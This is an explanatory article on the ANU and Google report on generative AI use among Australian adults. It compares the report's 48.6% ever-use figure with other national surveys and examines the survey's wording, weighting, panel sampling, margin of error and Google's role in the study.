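# AI Adoption in Australia: the ANU and Google report on who uses generative AI

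## What the report is and how surveys count AI users

In July 2026 the Australian National University (ANU) announced that almost half of Australian adults (48.6%) had used generative artificial intelligence. The figure comes from *AI Adoption in Australia*, a report that ANU made in partnership with Google. Herrington, Biddle and colleagues (2026) based it on one survey question, which they put to 3,577 adults in October 2025, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. The figure counts anyone who had chosen to use a generative AI tool even once, so it includes someone who asked ChatGPT for one birthday poem in 2023 as well as a programmer who uses it all day.

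### What respondents understood by generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content in response to a user's request, or prompt. Artificial intelligence also includes software that doesn't produce such content, such as a bank's fraud checks or a streaming service's recommendations. ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022, brought generative AI to the general public. The ANU survey took place just under three years later.

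A survey about generative AI has to explain the term, since many people have only a vague idea of what it means. In this survey, 3.5% of respondents had never heard of generative AI, and another 19.6% had heard of it but did not understand it. Herrington and colleagues told all respondents that the term meant deep-learning models that learn from data and then produce "high-quality" text, images or other material when a user gives them a prompt. In deep learning, a program with a very large number of adjustable settings works through examples until it can produce similar material, without anyone writing the rules by hand.

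The definition gave ChatGPT, OpenAI's image generator Dall-E and Anthropic's chatbot Claude as examples. It didn't name Google's Gemini to respondents, although the report's introduction and the press release both list it. People who had used only Gemini had to count it among the "several others" at the end of the list. Most probably did, but the survey may have missed a few who would have remembered using Gemini if they had seen its name.

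The researchers also told respondents to count only deliberate use of generative AI, not the use of products that have it built in. For the 48.6% figure, typing a question into ChatGPT counts as use, but seeing an AI-written summary above the results of a web search for a train timetable does not.

### Who wrote it, and when

Jessica Herrington, Safiya Okai-Ugbaje and Ellen O'Brien of ANU's School of Cybernetics wrote the report with Nicholas Biddle of its School of Politics and International Relations, according to the project page by Herrington and colleagues. The larger of the project's two parts is a survey in ANUpoll, ANU's series of national opinion surveys. It covered people's interest in new technology, their use of generative AI, what they thought they gained from it, what held them back and who they thought should govern it. It also included an experiment in which respondents judged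 a fictional professional who had written a document with AI.

For the smaller part of the study, the researchers interviewed 15 senior people from nine organisations, including federal departments, the consulting firm KPMG and ANU. These interviews can show how some leaders in early-adopting industries reason about AI, but only the population survey can support national estimates. The report's introduction also describes a survey of organisations, with a broader definition of AI that covers predictions, recommendations and decisions. The report gives no results from such a survey, and its executive summary lists only the population survey and the interviews.

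ANU announced the findings almost nine months after the survey ended. Fieldwork began with a pilot sample on 8 October 2025 and ended on 19 October. ANU entered the report by Herrington and colleagues in its open repository on 27 February 2026, but the title page is dated May 2026. The press release, ANU's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026), is dated 9 July. The file that the School of Cybernetics offers for download has the word "UPDATE" and the date 22 July 2026 in its internal name, so somebody revised it, or at least saved it again, about two weeks after the announcement.

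The 48.6% figure is for October 2025, though it can look like a figure for February, May or July 2026, depending on which of these a reader picks up. It was about nine months old when it made the news. That delay matters because 32.3% of the users in the survey recalled starting within the previous six months. With so many new users, the figure can go out of date between the fieldwork and the press release.

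### Why one country has several correct figures

Estimates of the share of Australians who use AI range from well below 48.6% to well above it. They differ partly because the surveys were run at different times and found their respondents in different ways. A good deal of the variation comes from what each survey counts as use.

In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, 50 have used a chatbot or an image generator at least once. Of those 50, 35 used one in the past four weeks, and ten of the 35 use one every day. A pollster who asks whether people have ever used generative AI reports 50%, one who asks about the past four weeks reports 35%, and one who asks about daily use reports 10%. All three results are correct, and they differ only because the pollsters asked different questions.

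The first of these measures, ever-use, has a peculiarity: for any one person it can only go up. Somebody who tries a chatbot, finds it useless and gives up stays in the count for good. Ever-use is therefore a fair measure of how far a technology has spread and a poor one of how much it matters in people's lives. The ANU data show how wide the gap can be. When users said how often they used generative AI at home, 48.2% chose less than once a week and only 8.6% chose every day. Applied to the 48.6% who had ever used it, those answers make roughly 25% of adults weekly users at home and 4% daily ones. (Some people use it more at work or in their studies, so these are not totals for all use.)

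Other Australian surveys measure use over a recent period. The Australian Digital Inclusion Index's *The AI Divide in Australia* (2025) is part of a long-running project on who can get online, who can afford it and who has the skills to benefit. Its researchers asked people in 2024 whether they had "recently" used a generative AI tool, and 45.6% had. One respondent may take "recently" to mean this week and another this year. The market research company Roy Morgan used a fixed period, which is more precise. Its release *13.6 million Australians now use AI tools like ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 58% of people used an AI tool in an average four weeks of the March quarter of 2026.

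The Index's 45.6% is the share of adults who had used generative AI recently, while ANU's 48.6%, from about a year later, is the share who had ever used it, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth in use. Anyone who has used it recently also counts as having ever used it. If 45.6% of adults were recent users in 2024, then at least that share had ever used it by then, and probably more. The share who had ever used it therefore grew by at most three points.

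A third of the users in the ANU survey said they had started within the previous six months or so. If they were right, only about 33% of people had ever used generative AI by the autumn of 2025, well below the Index's figure for recent use the year before. People are bad at remembering when they first did something, which may explain part of the conflict. Differences in how the two surveys drew their samples and worded their questions presumably explain the rest. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show how fast use was growing.

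Counting embedded AI makes an even larger difference. Suppose that another 25 people in the invented town have never opened a chatbot but regularly read the AI-written summaries above their search results. A pollster who counts them can report that 75% of the town uses generative AI. The ANU survey gives a rough idea of this group's real size, because it asked all respondents whether they were aware when they were interacting with generative AI inside another product. Among people who had deliberately used generative AI, 72.8% said yes. Among those who had not, 37.8% said yes, and these people make up about 19% of all adults.

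If all of them really had encountered embedded AI, about 68% of respondents would have had knowing contact with AI of either kind. But the question was about awareness, and a confident yes is weak evidence that someone has noticed anything in particular. People who read an AI summary without realising it are harder to count, because no survey question can identify them. This is a good reason to ask about deliberate use, which respondents can report. Roy Morgan similarly counts active use of Gemini and excludes what comes with an ordinary Google search.

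A survey's minimum age has little effect on the percentage of people it finds using AI. ANU surveyed adults, whereas Roy Morgan included people aged 14 and over. In Roy Morgan's data, 66% of people aged 14 to 17 used AI tools, eight points above the overall average, but the group covers only four years of age out of some seventy. Leaving it out would lower the overall percentage by about half a point. Excluding older people would change the percentage far more, because use drops to 31% among people aged 65 and over. A survey restricted to workers or people of working age will therefore produce a much higher figure than one of all adults, and that figure does not represent the country as a whole. Including teenagers does raise estimates of the total number of users, which headlines may give in millions.

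Online surveys can also overstate AI use because they miss people who are not online. If four of the 100 townspeople have no internet connection and have never used AI, an online survey can draw only on the other 96. Fifty of those use AI, so the measured share is 52% instead of 50%. The ANU survey used an online panel, a standing pool of people who have agreed to answer surveys on the internet. The Index's sample includes people who do not use the internet or would struggle to fill in an online form, as Hegarty, McCosker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Australia is facing an ‘AI divide’, new national survey shows*.

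*Measuring Australia's Digital Divide* (Thomas, McCosker and colleagues, 2025), the Index's main report, puts the wholly unconnected at only 1.8% of Australians. If the ANU survey had missed exactly that group, and none of them had used generative AI, the corrected figure would be 47.7%, less than a percentage point below the survey's result. However, the same report classes 20.6% of Australians as digitally excluded or highly excluded, on a scale that combines access, cost and skill. Many of these people have some connection but seem unlikely to join an online panel, and they are less likely than most to have tried a chatbot. An online survey could therefore overstate the use of generative AI by more than the 1.8% figure suggests.

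### What happens when the label drops off

A percentage of this kind is hard to interpret without its exact wording, which people often drop when they repeat the figure. ANU's press release used the words "at least once". The university's magazine, *ANU Reporter*, reprinted the text under a new title, *Many Australians are using AI but attitudes towards the technology vary*, which implies current use even though the figure counts people who had ever tried the technology.

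WIN News went further in its television coverage, reporting that almost half of those surveyed use generative AI for complex tasks, big chunks of work or creative activities. The School of Cybernetics posted a transcript in ANU's *How do Australians use AI?*. The broadcast combined two findings. The survey asked about complex tasks only if users had already agreed that generative AI saved them time. Of the 72.2% of users who agreed, 59.3% said they spent some of the saved time on more complex tasks. When adults who don't use generative AI are included, this comes to about 21% of all adults, less than half the share in the broadcast.

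The clearest case involves a different set of numbers. Xinhua's *Over 13 mln Australians use AI in daily lives* (2026), an October story from the Chinese state news agency, reports that 13.6 million Australians use AI tools daily, including 74% of people aged 25 to 34 and 72% of those aged 35 to 49. The story attributes the figures to the annual report of Jobs and Skills Australia, a federal agency. All three match figures that Roy Morgan, a market research company, published in June, but Roy Morgan's figures count people who used AI in an average four weeks. The error arose somewhere between the two publications. In the invented town, the same error would give a count of 35 daily users instead of ten.

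## What Australian surveys had found before October 2025

Pollsters were surveying Australians about ChatGPT within four months of its launch in November 2022, but the earliest surveys mostly covered opinions rather than use. By October 2025, when ANU ran its survey of use, at least five other research teams had estimated how many Australians used generative AI. Their national figures ranged from 24% to 56%, partly because use grew over two years and partly because the teams asked different questions and reached different groups of people.

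### From opinions to users

YouGov's *What Australians think about ChatGPT* (2023) reports an online survey of 1,041 residents, conducted between 16 and 20 March 2023. Of those who had used ChatGPT, 81% expected it to have a positive effect on their lives. Among people who had heard of it but not used it, half expected no effect and a fifth expected a bad one. A single survey can't show whether using ChatGPT made people more positive about it or whether people who already expected to like it were more likely to try it.

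In April 2023, ANU asked almost 4,500 adults about AI in an earlier round of ANUpoll. Biddle (2023) used the answers in *Views of Australians towards science and AI*, which describes attitudes to science in general and covers AI as one of several technologies. Only 17.4% agreed that AI and automation would create more jobs than they eliminate, and far fewer people expected a positive effect from AI than from solar energy, wind energy or vaccines. According to ANU's *Australians sceptical when it comes to future of AI*, 20% were more excited than concerned, 34.4% were more concerned than excited, and the rest were equally excited and concerned. These findings are about attitudes, so they provide no baseline for the 48.6% in the 2026 report, which Biddle also worked on.

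*Adult Media Literacy in 2024* (Notley, Chambers and colleagues, 2024), a study of adults' ability to use, make and judge media, found that 39% had used AI text tools such as ChatGPT and 16% had used AI image tools. Between January and April 2024, the researchers surveyed a representative sample of 3,852 adults, plus extra respondents from First Nations and culturally diverse communities. Meta Australia paid for the main survey, though the researchers state that it had no say in the design or the findings.

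In *Most Australians are worried about artificial intelligence, new survey shows*, Notley and Chambers split the 39% into 13% who used text tools regularly in early 2024 and 26% who had only tried them. Another 59% of adults had not used generative AI at all, and 48% of this group, or about 28% of all adults, had no interest in it.

### Three surveys that found about half

Google, ANU's partner in the 2026 report, had earlier commissioned two surveys from the polling company Ipsos. Google and Ipsos' *Our life with AI* (2025) gives the question, which asked whether people had used "an AI application (such as ChatGPT, Gemini, or Claude)" in the last 12 months. In Australia the share who said yes rose from 38% in October and November 2023 to 49% in September and October 2024, according to Google's Australian blog. With about 1,000 Australians in the sample, Ipsos puts the uncertainty at 3.8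 points either way. If the 2023 sample was about as large, the rise of 11 points is uncertain by roughly five, so use clearly went up. (The news agency AAP's report, Dudley-Nicholson's *Australians use AI more than Americans and Europeans*, has use "up 13 per cent", which matches neither the 11 points nor the relative increase of 29%.)

The comparison with America in that headline is less reliable. Ipsos found that only 29% of people in the United States had used an AI application, 20 points below Australia, but it recruited the two samples differently (Azevedo Lohr, 2025, *Google / Ipsos Multi-Country AI Survey 2025*). The Australians came from online panels and from river sampling, which recruits people while they browse the web. The Americans came from KnowledgePanel, whose members Ipsos recruits by writing to randomly chosen addresses. People who choose to join online panels probably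 take up new software sooner than most, so the difference in recruitment may explain some of the 20-point gap.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. They asked how often people intentionally used AI for personal purposes, work or study, and report that half of Australians did so regularly. Less than a year before, Notley and colleagues had found that only 13% were regular users. Use had grown in the meantime, but the larger difference between the surveys is in their definitions. The Melbourne team asked about AI of every kind and counted "semi-regular" use as regular, so their 50% figure does not show how many people regularly used generative AI.

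The highest figure came from *Digital Lives of Australians 2025* (2025) by auDA, which administers internet addresses ending in .au. The research firm SEC Newgate surveyed 2,000 adults online for the report in February and March 2025 and found that 56% had used AI, up from 45% in 2024 and 24% in 2023. The share was above 70% among people aged 18 to 34 and among those who spoke a language other than English at home. It was 60% among men and 52% among women.

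auDA's report describes these people as users of generative AI, but its question was about AI and came with a list of eight purposes. Anyone who ticked at least one counted as a user. A list like this jogs the memory, and some items on it are broad. The most popular, at 30%, was finding an answer to a question. Someone who had read an AI-written summary above a page of search results could reasonably have ticked it, although ANU would not count that as deliberate use. This may be one reason why auDA's figure is higher than the one ANU obtained seven months later.

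### The Australian Digital Inclusion Index

Ipsos and auDA reached only people who were already online, whereas the Australian Digital Inclusion Index uses a sample of postal addresses. For the previous edition, a letter invited people to answer online and a later phase offered a paper form, according to the Index's *The Australian Internet Usage Survey* (2023). The Index's *How we collect the data* describes a similar approach for the 2025 edition, with posted invitations and a choice of online or paper. The Social Research Centre at ANU ran the survey.

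This method can reach people who never use the internet, but those with no interest in it may well throw away a letter about an internet survey. The sample could therefore still lean towards people who are comfortable online.

The fieldwork ran into 2025, although the Index's usual description is "data collected in 2024". *Australian Digital Inclusion Index (ADII)*, a government summary from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, dates the fieldwork from February 2024 to May 2025 and gives a total of 5,870 people. That total matches the three samples that Thomas and colleagues list: 3,065 people in the main survey, 1,998 First Nations people in urban, regional and some remote areas, and 807 in remote and very remote communities. The First Nations work seems to account for the late finish, since the ADM+S Centre, the research centre behind the Index, lists research sites for 2024–5.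 First Nations people make up only about 4% of the population, so late interviews with them could hardly have changed the weighted national result. The 45.6% who had recently used generative AI is therefore best read as a figure for 2024.

Thomas and colleagues found that recent use of generative AI fell with age. The share was 69.1% among people aged 18 to 34, 55.8% at 35 to 44, 44.1% at 45 to 54, 30.8% at 55 to 64, 15.5% at 65 to 74 and 10.6% from 75 on. Students had the highest rate, at 78.9%. Among people in work, 67.9% of professionals had used it recently, compared with 31.8% of labourers and 26.7% of machinery operators.

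Hegarty and colleagues report that the share was 62% for people with a bachelor's degree, 37.2% for those who had completed high school and 20.6% for those who had not. These comparisons don't adjust for other differences between the groups, such as age. Older Australians are less likely to have finished school, so some of the gap by education is due to age.

Among people who spoke a language other than English at home, 58.8% used generative AI, compared with 41.4% of those who spoke only English. (Hegarty and colleagues give 58.1% and 40.5%, a difference too small to matter.) The researchers suggest that AI's skill at translation may explain the gap, and it probably helps. But many people who speak another language at home are international students or young migrants in the big cities, who might use chatbots a lot even without translation. auDA found a similar gap in a quite different sample,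 so the pattern itself is fairly solid, whatever its cause.

The Index also shows that 60.2% of recent users had used the tools to look for information or advice for work or study, while 39% had created content for those purposes. Only 8.6% had used a chatbot for conversation or social connection, though the figure was 19% in remote areas.

Few people were paying for generative AI. Thomas and colleagues write that 13.7% "of Australians" paid for premium tools, but Hegarty and colleagues give almost the same number as a share of users. The number must be a share of users, because otherwise nearly every older user would have had to be paying. That means about 6% of adults were paying.

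### What the researchers mean by an AI divide

The Index came out on 5 November 2025, two and a half weeks after the ANU fieldwork ended. When it was released, its researchers warned of an "AI divide". The phrase was already in use, and they credit bodies such as the United Nations with raising the concern, but they added Australian figures. They modelled the idea on the older digital divide, the gap between people who can get online, afford it and use it well, and people who can't. They worry that generative AI will divide people along the same lines and widen the existing gap.

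Hegarty and colleagues argue that generative AI works best for people who can ask a good question and judge whether the answer is reliable. The Index has found for years that these skills are unevenly spread. As companies build the technology into search engines and office software, people without the skills may find it harder to get information, services and work. They are also easier targets for scams made with AI. The researchers add that a bad experience can reduce people's confidence and make them withdraw further. They want governments to set targets for improving people's skills.

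The survey supports the first part of this well. Thomas and colleagues class 20.6% of all Australians as digitally excluded, compared with 66.5% of people aged 75 and over and 40.9% of First Nations people. Recent use of generative AI was also below average in both groups, at 10.6% and 36.6% respectively. Language is the clearest exception, and the researchers see it as a possible new opportunity. In the ADM+S Centre's *Digital divide narrows but gaps remain for Australians as GenAI use surges* (2025), chief investigator Julian Thomas describes new opportunities as well as new divides.

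The Index has no data on whether non-users lose anything by not using generative AI. A retired person who sees no use for a chatbot falls on the wrong side of the divide in its figures but may not be any worse off. Gaps of this kind also don't have to last. The digital skills score of people aged 75 and over rose from 23.3 to 41.5 out of 100 between the 2023 and 2025 editions, although they remained far behind everyone else.

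### How fast use had grown

In date order, the national figures look like a steady climb.

| Fieldwork | Source | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | auDA | AI for any listed purpose | 24% |
| Oct–Nov 2023 | Google and Ipsos | An AI application in the last 12 months | 38% |
| Jan–Apr 2024 | Notley and colleagues | Text-based generative AI, ever | 39% |
| 2024 | auDA | AI for any listed purpose | 45% |
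| From Feb 2024 | Thomas and colleagues | Generative AI, recently | 45.6% |
| Sept–Oct 2024 | Google and Ipsos | An AI application in the last 12 months | 49% |
| Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | Gillespie and colleagues | Any AI, regularly or semi-regularly | 50% |
| Feb–Mar 2025 | auDA | AI for any listed purpose | 56% |

The smoothness is partly luck, because the rows measure different things. Only auDA and Google have figures for more than one year in the table, so only theirs can show a trend. Both point to rapid growth. auDA's share more than doubled in two years, rising 21 points in the first year and 11 in the second. The share of adults who had ever chosen to use generative AI is much less certain than its growth. In mid-2025, almost any estimate from 45% to 60% would have been defensible.

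### What nobody had asked

Much less was known about how users benefited from generative AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that 55% of Australians had experienced or observed benefits from AI, but this figure combines people's own benefits with those they had seen elsewhere, and it covers all kinds of AI. Between 48% and 63% of employees said AI had improved such things as efficiency and the quality of work at their workplace. No survey in the table had established what users did with any time they saved.

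The surveys also gave little information about why people didn't use generative AI. Notley and colleagues found that nearly half of non-users weren't interested, but not why. auDA found that people were more likely to avoid generative AI for security reasons than any other online activity on its list, including online dating. But security is only one possible reason, and the finding doesn't show whether measures such as training or better protection of personal data would change anyone's mind.

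The largest gap in these surveys was in views on acceptable use. Researchers had repeatedly asked whether AI needed regulation, and most people said it did. They had also asked about behaviour. In the Melbourne study, 60% of Australian employees admitted hiding their use of AI at work, and 51% had passed off its output as their own. But researchers had not asked the public how they would judge a professional who wrote a document with AI, or whether admitting it would improve that judgement.

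## How the October 2025 survey was done and how far to trust 48.6%

ANU's October 2025 survey sampled 3,577 adults from a commercial panel of volunteers. Random sampling error makes the headline figure of 48.6% uncertain by about two percentage points either way. The make-up of the panel adds another error that nobody can calculate exactly, though other surveys give some idea of its size.

### From 3,577 answers to one percentage

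The respondents were members of the Australian Consumer Panel, run by a company called the Online Research Unit. They first answered a question about their interest in emerging technology. Next they read the definition of generative AI and said what they thought of it, how well they understood it and when they had first heard of it. They were then told to count only deliberate use before answering the question that produced the 48.6% figure.

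The definition describes the models as able to produce "high-quality" content. Seeing this flattering phrase just before being asked for their opinions may have made people slightly more favourable, but it is much less likely to have changed what they said about their own past use.

Herrington and colleagues weighted the answers by raking, which adjusts a sample to match the population on one trait at a time and repeats until every trait fits. They matched age and sex to population estimates from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, education to the 2021 Census, and employment to the official Labour Force Survey.

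An invented example with two traits shows how raking works. In the population, 40% of adults are under 50 and 30% have a degree. A pollster gets 100 responses, 50 from people under 50 and 40 from graduates, so the sample has too many of both. To correct for age, the pollster counts each younger person as 0.8 of a person and each older one as 1.2. Graduates now make up 36% of the total, which is still too many, so the pollster scales them down to 30% and everyone else up to 70%.

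That fixes education but makes age wrong again, because people under 50 are now only 37.5% of the total. The pollster corrects age, then education, and keeps alternating. Each correction is smaller than the last, and after a few rounds both traits match.

| Group | Responses | After matching age | After matching education | Final weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 30 | 24 | 20 | 20.8 |
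| Under 50, no degree | 20 | 16 | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| 50 and over, degree | 10 | 12 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 50 and over, no degree | 40 | 48 | 52.5 | 50.8 |

Suppose 80% of younger graduates use AI, along with 60% of other younger people, 40% of older graduates and 20% of other older people. AI use would be 48% in the raw responses and 42% after weighting.

Raking can correct only for the traits it uses. In the example, 40 older people without degrees represent about 51% of the population. If those who join survey panels are unusually keen on computers, weighting makes the bias worse, because their answers count for more.

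### The margin of error

If the 3,577 people were a simple random sample, the standard error would be the square root of 0.486 × 0.514 ÷ 3,577, which is 0.84 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 would give a 95% margin of error of 1.6 points, or a range from 47.0% to 50.2%.

Weighting widens the margin of error because the result depends more on the people with large weights. Pollsters express this loss of precision as an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. Accent Research's *Federal Political Snapshot* (2025), an online poll that finished the day before ANU's fieldwork began, had 1,997 respondents but an effective sample of 1,641. The loss was greater in a late-September poll, for which YouGov's *Short Methodology Statement* (2025) reports 1,329 respondents and an effective sample of 880.

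Herrington and colleagues publish neither an effective sample size nor a margin of error for the 48.6%. The margin would be 1.8 percentage points if their weights reduced precision as much as Accent Research's did, and 2.0 points if they reduced it as much as YouGov's did.

AI Adoption in Australia estimates its standard errors with the bootstrap. A computer draws 3,577 respondents at random from the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, and recalculates the percentage. It repeats this 250 times, and the spread of the results shows roughly how much the percentage would vary from one sample to another.

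The margins of error are wider for smaller groups. In a group of 300 people, a result near 50% has a margin of error of almost six percentage points either way, even before accounting for weighting.

### A panel of volunteers

These margins cover only chance variation in who was sampled, not the effect of missing people who would never join a survey panel. In a probability sample, researchers pick people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as phone numbers or postal addresses. The Australian Consumer Panel doesn't work that way. Biddle and Gray (2024) used it a year earlier in *Perceptions of democracy and other political attitudes in Australia* and call it Australia's "most academically rigorous, non-probability panel", citing the company's own website in an endnote. Biddle also worked on the AI report, which calls its sample "nationally representative" and doesn't mention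 that the panel is a non-probability one.

ANU had used a probability panel, Life in Australia, for ANUpoll since 2017. The Lowy Institute's *2025 Report* (2025), which describes a poll on the same panel, calls it the only probability-based online panel in the country. ANU's *Methodology* web page still lists Life in Australia as the source of ANUpoll's respondents. It also states that opt-in panels lack the statistical properties needed to calculate sampling errors and confidence intervals. By that standard, ANU should not attach a margin of error to the 48.6%.

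Lavrakas, Pennay and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Probability-Based Surveys and Nonprobability Online Panel Surveys in Australia*, are a little more lenient. They agree that the standard formulas don't apply to nonprobability panels, but they list the bootstrap among the accepted ways of reporting precision and use it themselves. Herrington and colleagues' choice of method is therefore defensible, as long as nobody mistakes the result for the total error.

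Neither Herrington and colleagues nor WPP's *The Online Research Unit*, a short profile of the company, explains how the panel recruits its members. Lavrakas and colleagues learned from four other Australian panels that their recruitment methods included banner advertisements, social media, direct mail, partnerships and referrals. Far fewer than 1% of people who see an invitation to join such a panel accept it.

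To measure the effect, Lavrakas and colleagues put the same questions to eight samples of about 600 Australians each in late 2015. Three were probability samples, and five came from unnamed commercial panels. They chose questions for which good official figures exist, including smoking, drinking and private health insurance. Before weighting, the probability samples differed from the official figures on health and wellbeing by an average of 3.7 to 4.6 points, and the commercial panels by 6.4 to 10.3. Weighting made four of the five commercial panels less accurate. The panel that came closest to the population on traits such as employment and home ownership was the least accurate of all on health and wellbeing, so a sample can match the population on such traits and still give a wrong picture of what people do.

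Newer results are more favourable to commercial panels. Lethborg (2023), in *Probability-Based Panel Performance Compared to Other Survey Modes*, compared four of them with Life in Australia and a telephone survey. Across 19 measures, the commercial panels were off by an average of 5.6 points, compared with 4.5 for both Life in Australia and the telephone survey. Individual commercial panels ranged from 5.0 to 6.7 points. The commercial panels also cost between a fifth and a half as much as Life in Australia, which is a practical reason for ANU to use one.

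Lethborg and the earlier study's four authors all worked for the Social Research Centre, an ANU-owned company that runs Life in Australia and competes with commercial panels, so they had a reason to want this result. But they measured the errors against official statistics, and researchers in Europe and North America had already reached a similar conclusion.

Lethborg's figures suggest that using a commercial panel adds about one point to the average error. It could add more for questions about AI, which neither study covered. Lavrakas and colleagues cite evidence that commercial panels have too many early adopters of technology and heavy users of the internet and social media. That may not matter much for a question about private health insurance, but it is a serious problem for a question about ChatGPT and would push the 48.6% up.

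Kocar and Baffour (2023), in *Comparing and Improving the Accuracy of Nonprobability Samples*, tested weighting by people's internet habits on five Australian panels and found inconsistent evidence that it improves accuracy. The choice of statistical method made little difference. Having good data on the right traits from a large probability survey mattered most.

### People the sample may have missed

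Leaving out people who are offline makes only a small difference to the 48.6%. They made up 3.3% of Life in Australia's members in August 2022, according to *Recruiting an Australian Probability-Based Online Panel* (Phillips, Pennay and Ward, 2022). At that share, the figure would fall only to 47.0% if none of them had used generative AI.

AI use obviously differs between Australians who are online and those who aren't, although the ANU researchers could point out that *Do We Have to Mix Modes in Probability-Based Online Panel Research* found only minor differences between the two groups on average.

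The weighting also leaves out where people live and what language they speak at home. In ANU's own results, use of generative AI varies with where people live, and opinions about it vary with home language. Other pollsters weight by location, as Essential Research's *Essential Report Disclosure Statement* (2025) shows, and Lethborg weighted by both location and language.

Weighting by location would have changed the 48.6% result by a fraction of a point. Herrington and colleagues found that 53.2% of people in capital cities had used generative AI, compared with 39.5% of people elsewhere. For those figures to average 48.6%, about 66% of the weighted sample must have lived in a capital city, and roughly two-thirds of all Australians do.

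The same calculation for language shows that the sample had too few people who spoke another language at home. Of these people, 53.8% had a positive view of generative AI, compared with 32.2% of those who spoke only English and 35.8% of everyone, which implies that they made up only about 17% of the weighted sample. The figures Thomas and colleagues published for the Digital Inclusion Index imply about 24%. In the Index, people who spoke another language at home were also 17.4 points more likely to have used generative AI recently. If the gap in ever having used it was similar, this shortfall lowered ANU's figure by a little over one point.

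Before weighting, every sample that Lethborg reports on, including the probability samples, was 11 to 15 points away from the official figure for language.

The education target may also have lowered the result slightly. It dates from 2021, and the share of adults with degrees has been growing, so the weighted sample probably has too few graduates. If their true share was three points higher, the 48.6% would rise by less than a point.

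These errors roughly cancel out. That leaves panel members' enthusiasm for technology, and nobody has measured how much it affects the figure. The Digital Inclusion Index, which recruits by post, provides a partial check. It put recent use at 45.6% in 2024. Unless that is too high, the share who had ever used generative AI by October 2025 can't be far below 48.6%.

A range of 45% to 55% seems reasonable for the national figure, and "almost half" is a fair summary. The survey is not precise enough to justify the decimal place in 48.6%. Large differences between groups are more reliable than the overall figure. More than 70% of people under 35 had used generative AI, compared with 12.3% of those aged 75 and over, and no plausible fault in the panel could produce a gap that large.

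Other researchers may be able to improve on this estimate by reweighting the answers by language and location. ANU deposits each ANUpoll dataset in the Australian Data Archive, according to its methodology page.

### Google's part

The title page describes the report as "A Partnership between Google and ANU", but the report doesn't explain what the partnership involved. It has no statement of funding or competing interests, and it doesn't say whether Google paid for the survey, suggested questions or saw the results before publication. The repository record names no funder and doesn't mention Google. ANU's press release says "in partnership with Google" but doesn't give any terms.

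The word "partnership" doesn't show whether either partner paid the other. Herrington and colleagues also write that they collected the data "in partnership with" the Online Research Unit, a company they presumably paid.

Other researchers have been more open about their funding. *Trends in Australian Political Opinion* (Cameron, McAllister and Pietsch 2025) names the Australian Research Council as a funder of its election survey, gives the grant number, and lists contributions from ANU and Griffith University. Notley and colleagues ruled out any influence by their sponsor, Meta Australia. A similar statement in the ANU and Google report would have answered most of the questions about Google's role.

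Google funds other work at ANU. In March 2026 ANU announced that the company was paying for six streams of research and teaching in its School of Computing, on subjects including robotics and how language models persuade people, but it didn't give the amount. The School of Computing is in the same college as the School of Cybernetics, where three of the report's four authors work. ANU is not the only Australian university receiving Google money. In the same month, the University of Sydney (2026) announced funding for six projects from Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm. Neither announcement mentions the AI survey.

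There are reasons to expect some bias, since Google sells generative AI and benefits if people think everyone else is already using it. Google also campaigns for wider adoption in Australia. *Building Australia's Future* (Lovett, 2026), a post by Google Australia's director of government affairs and public policy, promotes a report on the opportunities of AI by the research agency Public First. Public First has warned that an "AI adoption gap" could cut the potential economic benefits by 27%. Herrington and colleagues also warn of gaps in use and recommend investment in skills. They consider it unrealistic for Australia to build wholly new models and favour adapting existing ones, which would suit Google as a supplier of such models.

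The choice of questions could also introduce bias. The survey asked people about eleven things that might limit their use of generative AI, but inaccurate AI output was not one of them. The people ANU interviewed often raised this problem. The omission could have an innocent explanation, such as the researchers not having thought of it.

The evidence that Google's sponsorship did not inflate the result is stronger, at least for the 48.6%. The researchers told respondents to leave out AI built into search engines and other products, although counting it would have raised the figure. Their definition named ChatGPT and Claude but not Google's own Gemini. The result is also no higher than the 49% that Google's survey with Ipsos found a year earlier, even though the Ipsos question covered only the previous 12 months.

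Several other findings are unwelcome for a technology company. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that concerns about personal data limited their use of AI, two-thirds wanted government to govern it, and fewer than half trusted technology companies to manage it responsibly. Google either had little control over what the researchers published or chose not to use it.

Google could still have influenced which subjects the survey covered, but nothing in the method or results suggests that it inflated the 48.6% figure. The make-up of the panel is a better reason to treat that figure with caution.

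### What the published document leaves out

Besides the survey of organisations, the report's introduction mentions plans to compare Australia with other countries using published studies, but the results contain no such comparison. It also refers to 2025 as "this year" and cites web pages that the researchers consulted in January and March 2025. The introduction probably began as a research plan that nobody updated.

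The file ANU posted also lacks the full questionnaire and the appendices cited in the report. Herrington and colleagues refer readers to Appendix 2 for the interview questions and to Appendix Table A.10 for the statistical models behind the experiment on documents written with AI, but the file ends with the reference list. The project page has only the report and an infographic.

Readers need the missing table to tell which of two contradictory statements about one of the experiment's results is right. In the main text, the researchers write that respondents were more likely to want a label on a document when AI had produced a smaller share of it, but in the summary of the same section they write that a smaller share made people less likely to want one.

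## Who had used generative AI, how often and for what

By October 2025, most young adults and most graduates in Australia had used generative AI, but few people over 65 had. Users mostly used it to look up information. About half of them used it less than once a week, at least at home, so the 48.6% figure includes many people who did not use it regularly.

### Age, education and place

Age made the largest difference to whether people had used generative AI. Herrington and colleagues found that more than 70% of adults under 35 had used it, compared with 17.2% of people aged 65 to 74 and 12.3% of people 75 and over. They give no figure for people aged 35 to 64, who make up nearly half of all adults, but about half of this group must have used it, given the overall figure of 48.6%.

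The Australian Digital Inclusion Index (Thomas and colleagues) had found almost the same pattern a year earlier. Its figures for recent use among people aged 65 to 74 and those aged 75 and over were each only 1.7 percentage points below ANU's.

Use also rose with education. Among people with a degree, 66.7% had used generative AI, compared with 47.3% of those who had finished Year 12, the last year of school, or had a qualification below a degree, and 24.5% of those who had not finished Year 12. Managers and professionals were more likely to have used it than other workers. In capital cities, 53.2% of people had used it, compared with 39.5% elsewhere.

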